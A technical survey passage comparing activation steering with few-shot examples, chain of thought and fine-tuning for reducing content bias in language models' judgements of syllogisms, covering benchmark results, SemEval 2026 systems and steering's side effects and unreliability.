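Whatever a model picks up from solved examples in its prompt must be present in its activations by the time it answers. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, extracted this information and reused it. They showed a model several examples of a simple task, such as translating single words, and copied one activation, called a task vector, from an intermediate layer. When they substituted it for the corresponding activation while the model processed a new word without any examples, the model kept most of its few-shot accuracy. Todd and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, introduced the function vector, which serves the same purpose but is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads that carry the task.

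Both kinds of vector contain only what the model extracts from the examples. If a model mistakes four syllogisms for a test of believability, a task vector made from them will encode the same mistake.

*In-context vectors* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) builds a steering vector from pairs of examples, such as a rude sentence and a polite version of it. The researchers run the model on both texts in each pair and subtract one set of activations from the other. They then find the main direction that these differences share and add it to the activations of new inputs. Liu and colleagues report that this worked better than ordinary few-shot prompting on tasks such as removing toxic language and changing a text's style. The vector did not need a larger labelled dataset, so acting on activations seems to have been an advantage in itself, at least for style.

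A polite sentence differs from a rude one mainly in tone, so the difference between their activations should represent tone. It is less clear how to isolate validity this way, because an argument and the word "valid" differ in almost every way.

Valentino and colleagues' contrastive vector is also hard to build from four arguments, because it requires both right and wrong answers from the model. A model that judges 85% of arguments correctly will get all four right in about half of random draws (0.85⁴ ≈ 0.52), which leaves no wrong answers to subtract.

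Adding examples to the prompt may be an easier way to even out the comparison. At about 40 tokens each, 2,400 solved syllogisms would take up 96,000 tokens. Llama 3.1 8B accepts 128,000, so its prompt could include every syllogism used to compute its steering vector. If its accuracy then matched the steered model's, steering's earlier lead probably came from using more labeled examples.

### Two tests in which prompts did better

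*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The researchers trained a probe on each attention head to separate true answers from false ones. While the model wrote its answer, they shifted the outputs of the heads with the most accurate probes in the direction associated with true answers. This made several models considerably more truthful.

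The comparison with few-shot prompting limited every method to a small share of the questions so that the examples would fit in a prompt. With this little data, the examples did better than steering alone on the main measure, which combines truthfulness with informativeness, and using both did slightly better still.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting with steering on concept control, which means making a model include a given subject or feature in its answers. Another language model judged whether each answer included the concept, followed the user's instruction and was fluent. Prompting beat every steering method tested on two Gemma 2 models. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), Wu and colleagues later trained steering vectors with a better objective, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

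The prompts in AxBench were instructions, not solved examples, and instructions work well for concept control. A user who wants a model to mention bridges can ask for bridges, and the same request works for every question. The syllogism prompts already asked the models to judge validity, and they still made biased errors, so repeating the request gives them no new information. Correcting the bias also requires pushing the model in both directions, whereas concept control always pushes the same way. AxBench is therefore good evidence against a general claim that steering controls models better than prompts do, but it provides little evidence about correcting the content effect.

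### Two results for chain of thought

Researchers have used syllogisms to compare steering with chain of thought and fine-tuning. The results for chain of thought seem to conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that it cut the content effect from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B. In *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, chain of thought averaged 72.0 on bias-penalised accuracy, compared with 97.0 for Abstractors and 95.9 for fine-tuning.

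Both chain-of-thought prompts were instructions to reason step by step and then give a verdict. Neither included a solved example, so these results can't show how effective solved examples would be.

The two studies used different scores, but if all four kinds of syllogism count equally, one converts easily into the other:

bias-penalised accuracy = accuracy × (1 − |content effect|)

For Qwen2.5-32B with chain of thought, this gives 94.60 × (1 − 0.096) = 85.5. The studies have three models in common, and the table shows each model's bias-penalised accuracy in each study. The figures for Bertolazzi and colleagues are converted from their published accuracies.

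| Model | Direct answer, Bertolazzi and colleagues | Direct answer, *Abstract Activation Spaces* | Chain of thought, Bertolazzi and colleagues | Chain of thought, *Abstract Activation Spaces* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44.1 | 50.8 | 76.5 | 81.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 68.1 | 72.3 | 96.8 | 83.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.6 | 79.4 | 94.1 | 86.8 |
| Average | 62.6 | 67.5 | 89.1 | 83.9 |

On the models that both studies tested, the chain-of-thought averages are only about five points apart when put on the same scale. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the supposedly unfavourable study has the higher score. Most of the apparent conflict comes from three models that *Abstract Activation Spaces* tested and Bertolazzi and colleagues did not: Gemma 2 9B, which scored 69.9 with chain of thought, Ministral 14B (76.2) and Mistral 7B (34.3). Excluding Mistral 7B would raise the average in *Abstract Activation Spaces* from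 72.0 to 79.5.

Written reasoning improved all six models in that study, by 4 to 31 points. Across the studies, it reduces the bias but often does not eliminate it.

### Why Qwen 3 14B gained less in one study

The largest remaining difference is for Qwen 3 14B, which scored 96.8 in one study and 83.1 in the other. Qwen 3 models are specially trained to reason at length, and the length of their reasoning may explain the difference. *Abstract Activation Spaces* told the models to conclude "within a few sentences" and stopped them after 512 tokens. Bertolazzi and colleagues also asked for concise thinking, but did not specify a few sentences.

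A reply that reached the 512-token limit might have ended before the verdict. The marking program looked for phrases such as "final answer" or "therefore" followed by a verdict, and otherwise searched the last 200 characters for "valid" or "invalid". In an unfinished reply, it could have mistaken a word from the middle of the reasoning for the verdict. The paper doesn't report how many replies reached the limit, so this is a guess, but raising the limit would be an easy test.

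Bertolazzi and colleagues seem to have handled unreadable replies more leniently. With chain of thought, Qwen3-4B scored 95.51% on their test set's 120 invalid arguments with plausible conclusions. No whole number out of 120 gives that percentage, but 85 out of 89 does, so they apparently excluded about 30 replies from the calculation. This can't explain Qwen3-14B's high score, since all four of its accuracies fit the complete test set.

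The wording of the prompt also affects whether a model reasons at all. With the main prompt, chain of thought raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 75.68% to 89.66%. When Bertolazzi and colleagues tried two other wordings, the model mostly answered without reasoning, even though both prompts included instructions to reason. Averaged over the three wordings, its accuracy was 75.46%, about the same as without chain of thought.

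Even when a model does reason, it can go wrong in the way the prompt is meant to prevent. *Abstract Activation Spaces* gives this argument as an example:

All cows are mammals. Some mammals are not birds. So no birds are cows.

The model classified the argument as valid, with the explanation that a bird can't be a cow because a bird isn't a mammal. That is true, but the model used it as a premise when the argument doesn't include it. The only premise about birds is that some mammals are not birds, which leaves open whether other mammals are. Replacing "birds" with "brown animals" makes the mistake obvious, because all cows are mammals and some mammals are not brown, but many brown animals are cows.

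### Fine-tuning with the same labels

Fine-tuning is the most useful comparison for separating the effect of the labels from the effect of changing activations. *Abstract Activation Spaces* fine-tuned the model on the same 2,780 pairs of arguments as the Abstractors. The researchers split the pairs into three folds and tested on one after training on the other two, so each method had up to about 1,850 training pairs. For fine-tuning, they used the worded and lettered versions of each argument as separate training cases and trained the model to produce the correct verdict. They used PiSSA, a method that adjusts a small number of additional weights instead of retraining the whole model.

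The average of 97.0 for Abstractors covers all three folds. The paper says that the other two corrections were run on one fold and three models, although its main table also lists English results for the remaining three models without explaining where they came from. The paper's appendix gives a cleaner comparison, with the same fold for every method. These are the average bias-penalised accuracies for Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B:

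| Test language | Abstractors | Fine-tuning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 96.0 | 95.1 | 61.9 |
| French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese | 84.3 | 85.4 | 50.2 |
| Bengali, Swahili, Telugu | 66.1 | 66.9 | 52.9 |

Using a single fold changed the Abstractor scores in English by less than 1.5 points. Fine-tuning and Abstractors scored within about a point of each other in every group of languages. In English, fine-tuning scored higher on Qwen (98.6 against 95.0) and very slightly higher on Gemma, while Abstractors scored higher on Mistral (94.8 against 88.1).

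Changing the weights worked about as well as changing the activations when both methods used the same data. This suggests that most of the Abstractors' lead over chain of thought, which used no labels, comes from learning on labelled arguments. Mistral is an exception, which may reflect a real advantage of steering or a poor choice of training settings. The researchers trained Mistral for five passes through the data, Qwen for two and Gemma for one, and they report one fine-tuning run per model.

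Like steering, some fine-tuning methods, including PiSSA, are easy to switch off because they keep their changes in a form that can be removed. The study did not include a few-shot condition, so the comparison still lacks a few-shot prompt with the same 1,850 arguments.

### An outside test

SemEval's 2026 competition let teams use any method on the same questions, though the organisers encouraged open-weight models. This makes it a useful check on results that researchers obtained with their own test sets. The organisers supplied labelled arguments in English only. In the simplest of four subtasks, systems judged whether English syllogisms were valid. The others added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

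Two teams report a perfect combined score of 100 on the English syllogisms, and neither used a language model for the logic. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues describe one of these systems in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026). They had Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial Google model, replace the three terms of each argument with A, B and C and rewrite the sentences in standard form. A short program then identified the argument's form and looked it up in a table.

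The table is small because syllogisms have only 256 forms, of which 24 are valid. Each of the three sentences can be one of four types ("all", "no", "some", "some are not"), and the shared term can be placed in the premises in four ways, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 forms. *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2026) reached the other perfect score with the same kind of table.

Plausibility can't affect a table lookup, but it could still affect the rewriting, and an error there would make the program judge a different argument. Muhamad and colleagues' worked example contains such an error. Its first premise, "Some housecats enjoy chasing mice", becomes "All B are A", where B stands for felines and A for animals. This is probably a slip in the paper, since the system judged every test argument correctly.

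The theorem-prover system from *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* used a much smaller model, Qwen3 4B, to translate the sentences one at a time. These are the three systems' results on the English test set, in which the content effect includes label bias:

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash rewrites, table decides | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 3 Flash answers directly | 98.43 | 2.13 | 45.74 |
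| Qwen3 4B translates, prover decides | 95.29 | 3.21 | 39.08 |

The large gap between 100 and 45.74 comes from very few arguments. The test set has 191, so an accuracy of 98.43% means three wrong answers, though the text of the paper lists four. With about 48 arguments of each kind, an unbiased model of the same accuracy would show a content effect of roughly 2.0 by chance, almost exactly what Gemini 3 Flash showed. With no solved examples and no steering, Gemini therefore had no bias that this test could detect.

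That matters for judging corrections developed on older and smaller models. But the test may be too small or too easy to reveal any bias Gemini has. The UFAL-CUNI researchers simulated unbiased models at many levels of accuracy and found that only four submissions had a content effect significantly larger than chance would produce. Their own system came 19th of 35, but resampling the test arguments gave a 95% interval of about 27 to 43 for its combined score, so differences of a few points between systems are not reliable.

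### What the competition shows about small models

The bias was easier to see in Qwen3 4B. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* compared several ways of using this model on 500 arguments from the training set:

| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Model judges the argument in ordinary language | 84.17 | 14.67 |
| Model translates the argument, then judges the formulas itself | 79.22 | 20.21 |
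| Model translates the argument, prover judges the formulas | 95.83 | 2.28 |

Translating the argument did not help when the model still had to do the logic. The formulas kept recognisable words, such as "computer(x)" for "x is a computer", so plausibility could still influence the model. Formulas may also have been harder for the model to reason with. The prover worked from the same translations and made few mistakes. Of the system's 21 answers counted as errors on these arguments, the researchers traced ten to wrong labels in the dataset and only two clearly to the system.

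For larger models, changing the notation can be enough to improve accuracy. In an early experiment, Muhamad and colleagues compared the original English arguments with three rewritten versions. Accuracy rose from 92.10% on the originals to 98.95% in standard syllogistic form with letters and 96.85% in first-order logic (with symbols such as ∀ and ∃), but fell to 77.48% in a less common notation. Removing the content therefore helps only if the model handles the new notation well.

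Several teams trained models on abstract arguments instead of translating at test time. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *dutirshlee at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on arguments that used placeholders instead of real things and reached 96.34% accuracy. This is another sign that fine-tuning can bring a model of this size close to the best results without changing its activations at test time. Training on abstract material does not always work this well. *SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports a best score of 27.80 for small models trained on a mixture of ordinary language and logical notation.

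*AbstractReasoner at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Chowdhury, Pavlovich and colleagues, 2026) is the entry that comes closest to comparing corrections directly. The team tried chain of thought without examples, symbolic representations, activation steering and fine-tuning. Their best system was Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, which they fine-tuned on written reasoning and symbolic versions of the arguments. They also had a language model improve the prompt. Phi-4 scored 31.16, and Llama 3.1 scored 31.01 with the same treatment.

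Steering therefore did not perform best when one team tried all four approaches. But the best system combined fine-tuning with symbols, written reasoning and an optimised prompt, so its success can't be credited to fine-tuning alone. Chowdhury and colleagues also tested it on arguments held back from the training data rather than on the official test set, so its score of 31.16 can't be ranked against other teams' scores.

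### Where checking by rule stops working

The scores were no longer perfect when the competition added irrelevant premises to the English arguments. The system that Muhamad and colleagues built judged validity with 98.94% accuracy and a content effect of 2.0, compared with 95.78% and 5.0 for Gemini alone. Gemini was slightly better at identifying which premises mattered, scoring 98.94 to the system's 95.43.

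When the test combined irrelevant premises with several languages, the system's accuracy fell to 90.63%, compared with 86.98% for Gemini alone. Some errors came from the rewriting step, where the model chose an irrelevant sentence as a premise, so the table's verdict was correct but applied to the wrong argument.

Checking by rule also works only when a rule determines the correct answer. Logic provides one for syllogisms, so a program can do the part of the task where the bias causes errors. No such rule exists for admissions decisions, which the order of the applicants can influence, or for estimates, which an irrelevant number can shift. In such cases the model has to make the judgement itself, and the practical choice is between prompts, training and steering.

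## Side effects and limits of steering

Researchers have found two problems with steering. A model uses the same activations for logic, recalling facts and writing ordinary sentences, so a vector that corrects its judgments about syllogisms can make it worse at something else. The vector can also help on some questions and hurt on others of the same kind.

### Predicting ordinary text

To see whether steering damaged the models' general command of language, Valentino and colleagues measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts real text. If p is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next, then:

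perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

If a model gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, the average of ln p is −1.39. The perplexity (lower is better) is then 4, the same as if the model had guessed among four equally likely tokens each time.

The test used 2,000 web texts in each of three languages. Each model ran with the static steering strength that had worked best on syllogisms:

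| Model | English | Chinese | German |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.29 to 24.77 (+2.0%) | 49.81 to 51.35 (+3.1%) | 20.16 to 20.52 (+1.8%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 18.95 to 20.58 (+8.6%) | 34.00 to 38.17 (+12.3%) | 16.04 to 17.43 (+8.7%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.59 to 15.17 (+4.0%) | 18.41 to 19.07 (+3.6%) | 11.18 to 11.58 (+3.6%) |

Valentino and colleagues call these side effects minimal, which is fair for Llama and Qwen but generous for Gemma. Yet Gemma had the weakest steering of the three, with α at 0.6 compared with −0.9 for Llama and −1.5 for Qwen, so α alone is a poor guide to how much a vector disturbs a particular model.

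*Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports how Abstractors affected perplexity at different strengths. Perplexity rose by at most 5% at the maximum weights that worked best on syllogisms, about 0.4 to 0.6, and by more than 10% at 0.8 and above. The rise was similar in every language, so training the Abstractors on English did not seem to bias the models towards English.

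### Other kinds of reasoning

Valentino and colleagues also tried their syllogism vectors on two other logic tests, ProntoQA and Rulebreakers. The changes they publish are relative to each model's starting accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent and adds the change in percentage points, which is often smaller than the relative figure suggests:

| Test | Model | Unsteered | Steered | Change in points | Relative change |
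|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA | Llama 3.2 1B | 49.6 | 53.6 | +4.0 | +8.1% |
| ProntoQA | Gemma 2 9B | 62.2 | 52.2 | −10.0 | −16.1% |
| ProntoQA | Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.6 | 56.4 | +2.8 | +5.2% |
| Rulebreakers | Llama 3.2 1B | 40.2 | 38.6 | −1.6 | −4.0% |
| Rulebreakers | Gemma 2 9B | 92.0 | 85.6 | −6.4 | −6.9% |
| Rulebreakers | Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.2 | 88.2 | 0.0 | 0.0% |

ProntoQA gives a model several premises and asks whether a statement is true or false, so guessing scores about 50%. Llama and Qwen gained only a few points with steering and stayed close to 50%. Gemma was the only model clearly above 50% before steering, and it lost most of that margin with steering.

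All the accuracies in the table are multiples of 0.2 percentage points, as they would be if each test had 500 questions. If so, Llama gained 20 correct answers on ProntoQA and Qwen gained 14, and both gains could be due to chance. Gemma's loss of 50 is much less likely to be due to chance.

Rulebreakers includes arguments that look valid by their form but that a sensible reader would reject, such as "Anna is in Paris or in France. She is not in France. So she is in Paris." The form "A or B, not B, so A" is valid, but anyone who knows where Paris is can see that the conclusion is wrong. This is nearly the opposite of a syllogism task, because the model needs the world knowledge that misleads it on syllogisms. Steering helped none of the three models.

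### The cost of suppressing knowledge

An Abstractor moves activations towards those of text whose nouns have been replaced with letters, so it may remove information that a factual question depends on. A reader can still judge whether a syllogism is valid after this replacement, because the syllogism contains everything needed to judge it. But nobody can answer "Which river flows through Paris?" if "Paris" is replaced with "X".

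*Abstract Activation Spaces* tested this with MMMLU, a multilingual set of exam questions. Steering lowered accuracy more on factual subjects, such as geography, biology and world history, than on abstract algebra and formal logic. According to the paper, this suggests that Abstractors suppress factual memory but leave reasoning largely intact.

The pattern fits that explanation, but it could also arise because subjects with higher starting scores had more accuracy to lose. The questions have four options, so guessing scores 25%. A model that started at 80% in geography and 40% in algebra could lose 55 points in geography before it was guessing, but only 15 in algebra. Abstractors brought syllogism accuracy close to perfect, but the reasoning subjects also lost accuracy on average. If the syllogism gains reflected a general improvement in logic, scores in those subjects should have risen.

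Larger models can pay a much higher price. Huang and colleagues, whose debiasing prompts had mixed results on four families of bias, also steered Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B and reduced their bias scores by 26% to 32%. They then ran the steered models on 25 other benchmarks, which covered areas such as medicine, general knowledge and safety. Llama lost less than a point on average. Qwen's losses depended on the family of bias:

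| Bias that the vector targeted | Best strength for Qwen | Change on other benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement | 3.0 | −19.0 |
| Information processing | 3.0 | −10.8 |
| Social | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Response | 0.3 | −1.1 |

In Qwen, steering had the largest side effects for judgement biases, which the debiasing prompts had made worse on average. The benefit of steering is also less certain because, in a control experiment, random vectors reduced the biases too, and the learned vectors did only 1.6% better. Huang and colleagues conclude that many directions can influence bias. A less favourable possibility is that a strong enough push in almost any direction disrupts a model's usual behaviour, including its biases.

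### A repair that damaged correct answers

Steering can also have side effects within the task itself, on questions the model already answers well. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) studied Llama 3.2 1B on simple inferences about relationships. The model correctly accepted "Alice is a friend of Bob, so Bob is a friend of Alice". But it also wrongly accepted "Alice is married to Bob, so Alice is married to Alice" and missed all 4,957 contradictions in the test.

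They built a steering vector from the model's right and wrong answers, much as Valentino and colleagues did. When they applied it only to the contradictions, the model got every one right. When they applied the same vector to 500 inferences of the kinds the model already handled well, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model now called 298 of them contradictions.

Two further tests suggest that the vector changed the label but not the reasoning. Adding a constant to the score for the label "contradiction" had the same effect as the vector. The vector also worked fully when the researchers added it only at the answer, but not at all when they added it only during the written reasoning before the answer.

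Yuan and Vlachos write that no steering strength avoided the damage, but their table lists perfect accuracy at three weaker settings, so that claim needs checking. The case is also extreme. The model almost always gave the same answer, so the difference between its right and wrong cases was bound to reflect the label.

Their test, which checks how a vector affects cases the model already gets right, is still useful for other vectors. For syllogisms, belief-consistent items can serve as those cases. The task-difference vector lowered Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy on them by about 13 points, a smaller version of the same problem.

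### Other languages

People might want to steer a model in languages for which they have no labelled arguments. *Abstract Activation Spaces* trained Abstractors on English alone and tested them on machine-translated syllogisms in nine other languages, with 960 arguments in each. The scores are bias-penalised accuracy, which averaged 97.0 for steered models in English:

| Model | French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian, Chinese: unsteered | Same six: steered | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu: unsteered | Same three: steered |
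|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 42.9 | 86.1 | 55.2 | 64.8 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 57.5 | 86.9 | 54.0 | 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.9 | 89.0 | 47.0 | 73.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 63.5 | 90.1 | 58.0 | 79.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 30.0 | 75.4 | 47.6 | 53.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 49.2 | 86.1 | 50.4 | 69.2 |
| Average | 47.8 | 85.6 | 52.0 | 68.4 |

Most of the benefit carried over to the six widely used languages, even to Chinese, which has a different script and shares few tokens with English. The gains were much smaller in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, and Mistral hardly improved. According to the paper, models are trained on little text in these languages, so their activations are noisier and steering is less effective.

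The unsteered models scored slightly higher in those three languages than in the six better-known ones. The measure penalises judging by plausibility more heavily than always giving the same answer, so the higher scores probably don't reflect better logic. A model that understands a language poorly may be less biased only because it can't tell which conclusions are believable.

A separate classifier, trained on English activations to tell valid arguments from invalid ones, also lost some accuracy in the six languages and a lot in the other three. A few labelled arguments in the target language restored its accuracy, so reliable steering in Swahili may require collecting Swahili data first.

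### Inputs that move the wrong way

Most studies report steering's average effect, which can hide failures on individual questions. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) built contrastive vectors for 40 datasets, mostly about personality and opinions, in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question they measured steerability, or how much the model's preference for the intended answer rises per unit increase in α.

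Suppose that when α is −1, 0 and 1, the preference is 0, 1 and 2 on one question and 1.4, 1 and 0.6 on another. Steerability is 1 on the first question and −0.4 on the second. The average is 0.3, so the vector appears to work, although it moves the second answer the wrong way. In several of the real datasets, almost half of the questions had negative steerability.

Some of the variation came from the format of the answers. Depending on the dataset, a vector could move a model more easily towards "Yes" than "No", or towards "B" than "A", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when they built the vectors. Calibration can't remove this problem because it corrects for how much a model favours an answer, not for how strongly steering affects that answer.

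In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) investigated why steering is unreliable. They built vectors using seven types of prompt. Vectors from each type had the intended effect on average, but often had the opposite effect on individual inputs. Steering was more effective when the activation differences used to build a vector pointed in similar directions.

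A contrastive vector is an average of such differences, so it matters whether they point in similar directions. If two of them are (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average, (3, 0), is close to both. If they are (3, 0) and (−2, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), which points partly away from the second. Steering with it would push inputs that need the second change the wrong way. The content effect is a hard case because its two kinds of error need opposite pushes.

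*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis that follows up this work, highlights another finding by Tan and colleagues, that vectors carry over to new prompts best when the model already shows the intended behaviour without steering. This is a drawback for a correction, which matters most where the model doesn't yet behave as intended.

Changes in wording seem to be a smaller problem on syllogisms. Valentino and colleagues had GPT-4.5 reword the instructions and found that vectors built with the original wording still helped, although the best steering strength shifted somewhat. But this result is again an average over many arguments, so it can't show how often steering pushed the model toward the wrong answer.

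### Models trained to reason at length

A steering vector that works in one model may fail in a closely related one. *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, a study by Liu and Sreedhar presented at ICML 2026, compares Llama 3.1 8B with R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. Liu and Sreedhar wrote 470 contrastive items covering 11 kinds of bias, including base-rate neglect, which means ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is.

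The main measure was the lure rate, the share of answers containing the tempting mistake. It was 33.2% for Llama and 25.5% for the reasoning version, which remained vulnerable in some categories. In three of those categories, steering moved Llama's lure rate steadily from 69% at α = −5 to 31% at α = 5. Part of this 37.5-point range comes from negative values of α, which made the bias worse.

Liu and Sreedhar tried the same method at four layers of the reasoning version. It changed the lure rate by at most 5 points at any layer, with no consistent pattern, even though a linear probe could detect the bias in the model's activations.

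The steering may have failed because its direction comes from activations recorded before the model starts writing. A reasoning model may write hundreds of words before it answers, and the answer then depends on those words too. The steering may also have been too weak, since it barely changed the model's predictions in some additional checks. Liu and Sreedhar claim only that this simple kind of steering can fail, and leave open whether stronger or more flexible methods would work.

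Reasoning models may also need the correction less. In the open OLMo 3 family, the 32-billion-parameter model had a lure rate of 19.6% in its ordinary version and 0.4% in the version that reasons before answering. A model that avoids the lure can still give a different wrong answer.

### Steering only when a bias appears

One way to limit side effects is to apply the steering vector only when it is needed. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) does this for social bias. A small linear classifier checks the model's activations for signs of a biased response, and the method adds a debiasing vector only when the classifier detects them.

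How well the method works then depends on the detector. If it misses a biased case, nothing corrects the error, and a false alarm brings back the side effects. This approach is also harder to apply to syllogisms. When there are only two possible verdicts, detecting that the model is about to give the wrong one also reveals the right one, so steering is unnecessary. A simpler detector could identify logic questions and turn on steering for all of them. That would prevent side effects on factual questions, but steering would still cause the model to get some syllogisms wrong.

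### What steering costs compared with examples

The two corrections make different demands on the person using them:

| | Few-shot examples | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Any model that accepts text | Activations, so usually an open-weight model |
| Labelled data for syllogisms | Four or five solved arguments | 2,400 arguments for the contrastive vector, 2,780 pairs for the Abstractor study |
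| Settings to choose | Which examples, how many and in what order | Layer and strength for each model |
| Extra work for each question | About 40 tokens per solved syllogism | Almost none for a fixed vector, a second pass for Abstractors |
| Largest models tested on syllogisms | 9 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |

Once a vector exists, steering usually takes less compute to run than few-shot prompting. Tan and colleagues point out that it adds no tokens to the prompt, so the length limit on prompts doesn't restrict it. Even K-CAST's search for similar arguments adds little computation. Comparing one activation with 2,400 stored ones takes about 7 million multiplications in Llama 3.2 3B, which needs roughly 3 billion for every token it processes.

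Abstractors take more computation because the model has to read each question twice. If the question and instructions take 80 tokens, the second reading adds about as much computation as two solved syllogisms would. Examples that stay the same across questions can also add little computation, since many systems store and reuse the results of processing the start of a prompt.

Steering takes more preparation than few-shot examples. Huang and colleagues tried 31 strengths at three layers for each family of bias, or 93 combinations per model, and scored them on 100 questions. For judgement biases, the best setting was layer 15 with a strength of 2.6 in Llama and layer 0 with a strength of 3.0 in Qwen. The work has to be repeated for each new model, because a probe trained on one was no better than chance on the other. Examples need tuning too, but trying a different prompt takes no special software.

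Hardware is less of an obstacle for small models. Valentino and colleagues ran all their steering experiments on a single A100, a common data-centre chip, though limited computing power kept them to models of at most 9 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues steered models of 70 billion parameters or more, but they studied decision biases, not syllogisms. Usually, only the companies that run the largest commercial models could steer them.
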